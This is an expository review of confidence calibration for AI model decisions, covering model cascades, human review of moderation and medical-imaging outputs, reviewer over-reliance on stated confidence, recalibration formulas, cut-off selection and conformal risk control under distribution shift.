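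Burleigh attributes the 47% escalation rate of GPT-5.4 nano to underconfidence, but this can't be the direct cause. Burleigh chose each cut-off by comparing the results with the experts' labels, so raising all of the model's confidences would only have moved the cut-off. Weaker ranking and a larger gap in accuracy between the two models are better explanations. Underconfidence would matter if a company used an untested cut-off of 0.80 for every model.

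A larger model helps only if it gets right what the smaller one gets wrong. Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, derives how much confidence-based escalation improves accuracy compared with escalating at random. With two models, the gain, averaged over all escalation rates, is

a₁(1 − a₁)(AUROC₁ − ½) − a₂(1 − a₂)(AUROC₂ − ½)

where a₁ and a₂ are the accuracies of the small and large model. AUROC₁ is the AUROC of the small model's confidence for its own answers, and AUROC₂ is the AUROC of the same confidence for the large model's answers. Suppose the accuracies are 70% and 85%, and AUROC₁ is 0.80. If the small model's confidence is unrelated to the large model's mistakes, the gain is 6.3 points. If AUROC₂ is also 0.80, the gain is only 2.5 points, because many of the escalated questions are too hard for both models.

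Bouchard built cascades from eight models and tested them on five question sets with nine confidence measures. Two-model cascades were 2.1 to 8.2 points more accurate than the best single model with the same budget. Allowing more models did not improve accuracy in 118 of 135 comparisons, and improved it by at most 0.43 points in the rest. In simulations with a very good confidence measure (AUROC 0.90), a third model helped on four of the five question sets, but not when the measure also reflected difficulty that the models shared.

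Another option is to compare the two models' confidences and use the more confident model. This requires calibrated confidences as well as good ranking, because an overconfident small model would keep too many cases. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) found that calibrating the confidences first made routing more consistent and improved results on several data sets.

Sometimes escalation doesn't help because no available model can judge the case reliably. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested a cheap commercial judge that keeps its confident verdicts and passes the rest to a stronger model. When judging prose without a reference answer, every language-model judge tested was confident but did little better than chance.

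### Content moderation and medical images

A separate program can learn which cases need human review. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) trained one for content moderation. It predicts a model's mistakes from the model's token probabilities, its stated confidence and whether the model called the evidence or the moderation policy inconclusive. GPT-4o mini made 150 mistakes on a test set of about 900 text decisions. The program sent 148 decisions to review, while the best rule based on a single token-probability measure sent 331.

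Bachar and colleagues put the resulting costs at $38 for the program and $132 for the simpler rule, compared with $127 for no review. But their formula leaves out the loss from each caught mistake and then subtracts it as well, so it counts the benefit twice. Counting it once, and keeping their assumption that a review costs 64% as much as a mistake, gives about $123 for the program and $219 for the simpler rule. By the same calculation, both methods caught roughly 100 mistakes. The program therefore needed less than half as many reviews as the simpler rule, but it saved almost nothing compared with no review because reviews were so expensive. In a second test, on videos, the program reduced reviews for some models but gave no clear advantage for others.

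Learning to defer means training escalation rules to choose between a model and an expert. These rules are affected by selective labels, which are available only for some cases, depending on earlier decisions. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a setting where experts give feedback only on the cases they receive, and the feedback arrives late because they have a backlog.

In medicine, even a confidence cut-off of 0.99 may be too low. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* notes that more than 99% of screening mammograms show no cancer, so that cut-off would be useless for deciding which images a radiologist can skip. The cut-off has to be much closer to 1, where calibration is hardest to measure.

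*Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* reviews studies of AI systems that handle some X-rays without a radiologist. The systems handled 42.3% of the images on average, ranging from 15.0% to 99.8%. They detected 97.8% of abnormal images on average, so about 22 of every 1,000 abnormal images would pass as normal. *Vision transformer-based uncertainty quantification for triaging skin lesions* reports a simulation in which the model classified 92.4% of all skin lesion cases correctly. Sending the least certain 10% to a dermatologist raised the model's accuracy on the remaining cases to 95.1%, and sending 20% raised it to 98.2%.

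A clinic can use triage without leaving any images unread. *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage* describes a pilot at a Singapore clinic in which radiologists report the same day on X-rays that the AI classifies as abnormal and by the next day on the others. The AI affects only the order in which X-rays are reported, so the clinic can check every AI decision against a radiologist's report.

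### How reviewers treat high confidence

Escalation also depends on how reviewers use the model's confidence. In an experiment reported in *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people judged whether an AI's answers were right. The only useful clue to whether an answer was right was the AI's stated confidence, and after each of 50 answers, people learned whether they had judged correctly. When the AI was overconfident, people at first accepted 62% of its wrong answers, but only 19% over the last ten answers.

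People found it much harder to adjust when higher confidence meant lower accuracy. In that group, 44% still judged no more than 60% of the answers correctly in the last 20 trials, compared with less than 15% in the other groups. Most reviewers also don't get the immediate feedback that these participants did. Those who see only answers below a cut-off can't learn how often the answers above it are wrong.

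Wrong advice can mislead even experienced professionals. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* found that wrong feedback had smaller effects, lowering accuracy by 9.6% among radiography students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers.

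People also rely more on AI when they are unsure of their own answer. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants adopted the AI's answer in 81.8% of trials where they were least confident in their own, and in 35.9% of trials where they were most confident. Escalated cases are often hard for people too, so reviewers may be most likely to follow the model in the cases where it needs checking.

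Audits of accepted outputs have a related problem, because every output in the sample has very high confidence. If that leads auditors to overlook half the mistakes, the audit of 300 outputs would find four or five instead of nine, which is hard to distinguish from the three a calibrated model would produce. Auditors should therefore not see the model's confidence and, where possible, should record their own answer before seeing the model's.

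## Recalibrating where the decision is made

If an audit shows that the model's confidence is wrong near the cut-off, the company can correct the confidence or move the cut-off. A correction is a formula, fitted on labelled cases, that turns each stated probability into a new one without changing the model. Most of these formulas have only one to three adjustable numbers, so they can fix some local errors but not others.

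### Four ways to correct a probability

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of the stated probability q by a constant T, the temperature:

q′ = σ(ln[q/(1 − q)] / T)

A temperature above 1 moves probabilities towards 0.50, and a temperature below 1 moves them away from it. Probabilities of 0, 0.50 and 1 don't change. Temperature scaling works well if the model overweights all its evidence by the same factor. For example, a naive Bayes classifier that counts three copies of one clue as independent evidence turns a true probability of 0.80 into 0.985, and a temperature of 3 restores it to exactly 0.80.

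Analysts usually choose T by minimising log loss on held-out cases, though Kumaran and colleagues minimised ECE on 1,000 questions. With two possible answers, the correction doesn't change how cases rank by confidence, but with more options, analysts divide every option's logit by T, which can change the ranking. For example, at T = 0.5, a top option at 0.50 with another option at 0.49 rises only to 0.51, while a top option at 0.49 with three others at 0.17 each rises to 0.73.

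Plaud and colleagues show that yes-or-no threshold queries are enough to fit T when the probabilities are hidden. The company can then apply a threshold t to the corrected probability by subtracting T × ln(t/(1 − t)) from the score of "true".

Platt scaling fits a logistic regression of the outcome on the model's score s:

q′ = σ(γs + δ)

John Platt designed his scaling method for support vector machines, whose scores can be any number. *Beyond sigmoids* (Kull, Silva Filho and Flach, 2017) shows that the formula is exactly right if the scores within each class follow normal distributions with equal variance. The paper also warns against using the method on raw probabilities, because no choice of the parameters γ and δ leaves a calibrated model unchanged. If a perfectly calibrated model's probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the best Platt fit turns 0.99 into 0.93. Using the log-odds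 as the score avoids this problem.

Beta calibration, which Kull and colleagues introduced, has three adjustable numbers:

ln[q′/(1 − q′)] = a ln q − b ln(1 − q) + c

The correction depends mostly on a near 0 and mostly on b near 1, so it can adjust the two ends differently. Setting a = b gives Platt scaling on the log-odds, and also setting c = 0 gives temperature scaling with T = 1/a. Isotonic regression fits the best curve that never decreases, using only the order of the scores.

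| Method | Corrected log-odds (x = log-odds of q) | What it can't do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature scaling | x/T | Change 0.50, or raise one value above 0.50 and lower another |
| Platt scaling on raw probabilities | γq + δ | Leave a calibrated model unchanged |
| Platt scaling on log-odds | ax + c | Bend: it is a straight line in log-odds |
| Beta calibration | a ln q − b ln(1 − q) + c | Bend one way and then the other in log-odds |
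| Isotonic regression | Any rising series of steps | Follow a curve that falls |

Kull and colleagues compared the methods on 41 data sets. For the original version of AdaBoost, a boosting method, beta calibration had an average rank of 1.27 by log loss, ahead of Platt scaling (2.41), isotonic regression (3.12) and no correction (3.20). Isotonic regression usually ranked better on larger data sets. These were conventional classifiers, so the ranking may differ for language models.

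More data can't correct Platt scaling when its formula has the wrong shape. Rossellini and colleagues give an example with four equally common scores (0, 0.25, 0.50 and 1) in which it stays miscalibrated even with infinite data. They prove that isotonic regression's Cutoff Calibration Error shrinks towards zero as the data grows, whatever the data distribution. Their guarantee is loose, though, and requires about half a million cases to ensure an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence.

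### Two errors that need different temperatures

A single temperature cannot correct a model that is underconfident at one confidence level and overconfident at another. Suppose answers with a stated confidence of 0.70 are right 80% of the time, and answers at 0.99 are right 90% of the time. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by T. The log-odds of 0.70 and 0.80 are 0.85 and 1.39, so correcting the underconfidence at 0.70 requires T = 0.85/1.39 = 0.61. The log-odds of 0.99 and 0.90 are 4.60 and 2.20, so correcting the overconfidence at 0.99 requires T = 4.60/2.20 = 2.09.

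| Correction | Stated 0.70 (truly 0.80) | Stated 0.99 (truly 0.90) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| T = 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.999 |
| T = 2.09 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| T = 1.74 (lowest log loss if both are equally common) | 0.62 | 0.93 |
| Platt scaling on log-odds | 0.80 | 0.90 |

The temperature with the lowest log loss reduces the error at 0.99 from 9 points to 3, but increases the error at 0.70 from 10 points to 18. An analyst who saw only the improvement in log loss would miss the increased error at 0.70.

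Platt scaling on the log-odds fits both points because it has two adjustable parameters, but it may be wrong elsewhere. Here it would change a stated confidence of 0.50 to 0.77. If answers at 0.50 are right half the time, even beta calibration can't fit all three points with a rising curve, because its parameter b would have to be negative (−0.21). Isotonic regression could fit them, given enough cases at each confidence level.

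### Moving the cut-off

A single decision doesn't require correct probabilities everywhere. If accuracy rises with stated confidence, the company can find the value q* at which

r(q*) = t

and accept answers with a stated confidence of q* or above. These are exactly the answers it would accept after a perfect correction of every probability.

Suppose accuracy in the example rises in a straight line from 80% at a confidence of 0.70 to 90% at 0.99. With a decision threshold of t = 0.82, q* is 0.76, so a cut-off of 0.82 would reject some answers that are good enough. With t = 0.88, q* is 0.93, so a cut-off of 0.88 would accept some that aren't. With t = 0.95, accuracy stays below the threshold throughout this range, so the company should accept none of these answers.

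Temperature scaling followed by a threshold is another way to choose a cut-off. A temperature of 0.75 gives the right cut-off for t = 0.82, and a temperature of 1.31 gives the right one for t = 0.88. The company therefore needs a more flexible correction only if it uses several thresholds or also needs the probabilities to forecast costs.

To find q*, the company needs labelled answers on both sides of it, so it can't rely on labels from reviewed cases alone. The standard error of q* is roughly the standard error of the measured accuracy divided by the slope of the calibration curve. With 400 labelled answers near 0.93, the standard error of accuracy is 1.6 percentage points. Dividing that by the slope of 0.34 gives a standard error of almost five points for q*.

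If the curve were ten times flatter, the standard error of q* would be almost 50 points. The loss per answer would be small, because the affected answers would all have an accuracy close to t. But small changes in the sample could move the company from accepting nearly every answer to accepting almost none.

A falling curve is worse because there may be no good cut-off. In the earlier example with two equal groups, answers at 0.90 are right 95% of the time and answers at 0.99 only 90%. With t = 0.92, the company should accept only the less confident group, but any minimum confidence that includes that group also includes the other. Isotonic regression would give both groups 92.5%, so the company would still accept both. To accept only the less confident group, it would have to accept a range of confidence levels or find a better measure of confidence.

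Without labelled cases, the company may know only an upper limit on the calibration error. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (2022) examines how far to move a threshold in that situation. In its example, the benefit of treating someone who needs treatment is 19 times the harm of treating someone who doesn't, which puts the threshold at 5%. When the threshold is this low, understating a risk does more harm than overstating it, which is a reason to treat people whose stated risk is below 5%.

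### Fitting the correction around the threshold

If the company wants corrected probabilities but can fit only a simple formula, it can use a loss weighted mostly near the decision threshold t. In the two-temperature example, any temperature T above 1.56 gives the right decision for both groups at t = 0.95, and any T below 0.77 does so at t = 0.75. Fitting with a loss concentrated on either threshold would produce a temperature that works there, but no single temperature works at both.

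Brümmer and Doddington faced this conflict when they focused their speaker recognition correction on two high thresholds. The losses that worked best there were also less sensitive than log loss to the exact class weight. As the weighting across thresholds narrows to a single threshold, fitting the correction becomes the same as choosing the cut-off with the lowest total loss on the labelled cases.

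Threshold calibration formalizes the aim of getting probabilities right at the cutoffs where decisions change. Sahoo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable Decisions with Threshold Calibration*, define it for forecasts of numerical outcomes, such as how many days a patient will stay in hospital. The forecast gives a probability for every possible length of stay. A hospital might schedule a new patient if a current one has a forecast probability above 70% of leaving within three days.

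Forecasts are threshold calibrated if, for every such rule, they are calibrated on average among the cases on each side. For example, if each forecast gives a length that the stay has a 90% chance of not exceeding, then 90% of the stays on each side should be no longer than their forecast length. Sahoo and colleagues prove that forecasts are threshold calibrated exactly when they correctly predict the average loss from every such rule.

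The algorithm from Sahoo and colleagues finds the decision rule with the largest error, splits the cases by that rule, fits an isotonic correction to each part and repeats. The number of rounds it needs to bring the error down to ε is at most proportional to 1/ε². In tests on hospital stays and other data, it made losses more predictable but left their size about the same or slightly lower. Sahoo and colleagues point out that a forecaster who gives every patient the same overall distribution is threshold calibrated but of little use for decisions.

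For answers that are either right or wrong, the corresponding condition at a single threshold is that average confidence equals accuracy both among the accepted answers and among the rejected ones. Errors can still cancel within each group. Suppose the threshold is 0.80. Half of the accepted answers have a confidence of 0.82 but are right 76% of the time, and the other half have a confidence of 0.90 but are right 96% of the time. Average confidence and accuracy are both 86%, yet the company should have rejected the first half.

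*Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) proves that under a condition of this kind, called decision calibration, acting directly on the stated probabilities is still the best worst-case policy. The result applies to someone who knows only that the condition holds. A company that has also measured the 76% can use that figure to do better.

Stronger protection takes more data. Cutoff Calibration Error limits only the losses that a rising correction could avoid. Bairaktari and colleagues show that a guarantee covering every possible correction has to use this error raised to a power of at most two-thirds. Halving the estimation error then takes about eight times as many cases, rather than four times as many.

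### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control uses held-out cases to choose a cut-off that keeps an average loss below a target α. It doesn't correct the probabilities or require them to be calibrated. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, choose the smallest cut-off λ for which

[L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B] / (n + 1) ≤ α

where Lᵢ(λ) is the loss on held-out case i and B is the largest possible loss. They prove that the expected loss on the next case is then at most α. The next case must come from the same source as the held-out ones, and raising λ must never increase the loss on any case.

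The company could set the loss to 1 when it accepts a wrong answer and 0 otherwise. With 500 held-out cases and α = 0.02, it can lower the cut-off as long as it accepts no more than nine wrong answers among those cases, since (9 + 1)/501 is just under 0.02. With α = 0.001, it needs at least 999 cases, even if it accepts no wrong answers.

This limits wrong accepted answers as a share of all cases. If the company accepts half of its answers, a 2% limit allows up to 4% of the accepted answers to be wrong. The original guarantee doesn't cover the error rate among accepted answers, because raising the cut-off can remove a right answer and increase that rate. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the method can fail by almost any amount for losses that can rise in this way.

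Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, derives a guarantee for this case that depends on how stable the cut-off is. Its allowance above α is

2 × max(α, 1 − α) × E[K] / (n + 1)

where K is the largest number of places, in order of confidence, that the cut-off moves when one case is removed. K is usually small if confidence ranks answers well, but it can be large if the error rate stays close to α over a long range. Angelopoulos states the result as a limit on the error rate among accepted answers. But the derivation gives an allowance per case processed, so the company should divide it by coverage. With α = 0.05, n = 1,000, E[K] = 5 and half of the answers accepted, the limit is 6.9% instead of 5%.

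*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) instead limits the choice to m candidate cut-offs. The loss can then exceed α by an amount of order √(ln m / n), so halving the excess takes four times as many cases.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that the guarantee, even when it holds, is an average over possible sets of held-out cases as well as over new cases. A company has only one held-out set, and the cut-off chosen from it may be worse than average. In one of Angelopoulos and colleagues' tests, a model outlined polyps in medical images, and the method aimed to keep the average share of missed polyp pixels at or below 10%. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average was 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 points, so the measured share was probably above 10% in almost half of the splits.

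The guarantee also doesn't limit the error rate at each confidence level. Suppose the company accepts 900 answers at 0.99, of which 1% are wrong, and 100 answers at 0.91, of which 30% are wrong. The overall error rate is 3.9%, which meets a 5% target. But if a mistake costs as much as ten reviews, the company should review every answer with more than a 10% chance of being wrong, including all 100 answers at 0.91.

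An average can hide differences between groups of users or subjects in the same way. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tested a single cut-off on three small models. When the mix of groups changed, the error rate exceeded the permitted level in up to 47% of trials.

An alternative method sets separate cut-offs by subject and difficulty. On a set of science questions, it stayed within the error limit in all 500 trials for two of the models, but the share of answers it accepted fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. When the cut-offs didn't account for difficulty, the failure rate returned to 11%. On a harder question set, the method made the models abstain on every question, except for Llama 3.1 8B, where it still allowed some excess errors.

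### When the questions change

A correction reflects the cases used to fit it. If only the base rate changes, the odds formula can update the correction, but a change in difficulty can make it harmful. In the earlier example with easy and hard questions, a correction fitted on mostly easy ones raises 0.90 to 0.93. When customers ask harder questions, accuracy on answers originally given 0.90 confidence falls to 84%. The corrected confidence is then nine points too high, compared with six for the original.

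Recent tests of language models show that corrections often keep part of their benefit when the input changes. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) fitted a correction on ordinary text and applied it to the same text in capital letters. The capitals lowered the model's accuracy from 68% to 50% and raised its ECE from 0.170 to 0.260. The old correction reduced ECE to 0.169, and a new one fitted on capital letters reduced it to 0.116, so the old correction gave 63% of the new one's improvement. For a fine-tuned model, the old correction reduced ECE from 0.202 to 0.160 and a new one reduced it to 0.091, so the old correction gave only 38% of the new one's improvement.

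Recalibration can't fully correct for a change of language. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) compared English with other languages across 325 combinations of model and language. Accuracy fell by an average of 3.5 points outside English, but confidence fell by only 1.8. Cut-offs chosen to give 95% accuracy among accepted English answers therefore didn't give that accuracy in other languages.

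Resetting the cut-off for each language with 50 labelled items gave 93.7% accuracy on new items, and 500 items gave 94.9%. But coverage fell from 85% in English to 73% on average and 60% in Tamil, partly because confidence ranked answers less well. In Tamil, AUROC fell from 89.5 to 85.3 (out of 100). Fitting a temperature for each language with 500 items lowered ECE from 4.1% to 2.9%, but a temperature can't restore how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

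Some corrections carry over well to questions they weren't trained on. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) adjusted how models express confidence in words, training and testing on every pairing of three question sets. Average calibration error fell in all nine combinations, by 0.079 to 0.146 when the two sets were the same and by 0.039 to 0.149 when they differed. In *CALIBER* (2026), models trained to state their confidence on mathematics problems were also better calibrated than the best comparison method on GPQA and TriviaQA. The paper treats SimpleQA separately, as a more extreme change from the training problems.

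Averages like these can hide calibration errors at high confidence. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026), temperature scaling only partly corrected Mistral 7B's confidence on unfamiliar data, and the model remained overconfident in its most confident answers.

A correction can also be worse than none. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) uses how often a model's answers agree to calibrate it without labelled answers. One version reduced ECE from 0.14 to 0.08 when the language changed. Another, based on token probabilities, worked well on familiar questions but did worse than the raw token probabilities when fitted on one set of mathematics problems and applied to another. On PopQA, Moon's correction, fitted on TriviaQA, likewise made an outside threshold worse than always abstaining.

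To decide when to refit, Kull and colleagues suggest fitting a beta calibration curve to new labelled cases and measuring the area between that curve and the diagonal. A large area is evidence that the probabilities need correcting again. But this test weights every part of the range equally, so it may miss a small error near the cut-off. A company with one cut-off should label new answers close to it and check whether their accuracy is still near t.
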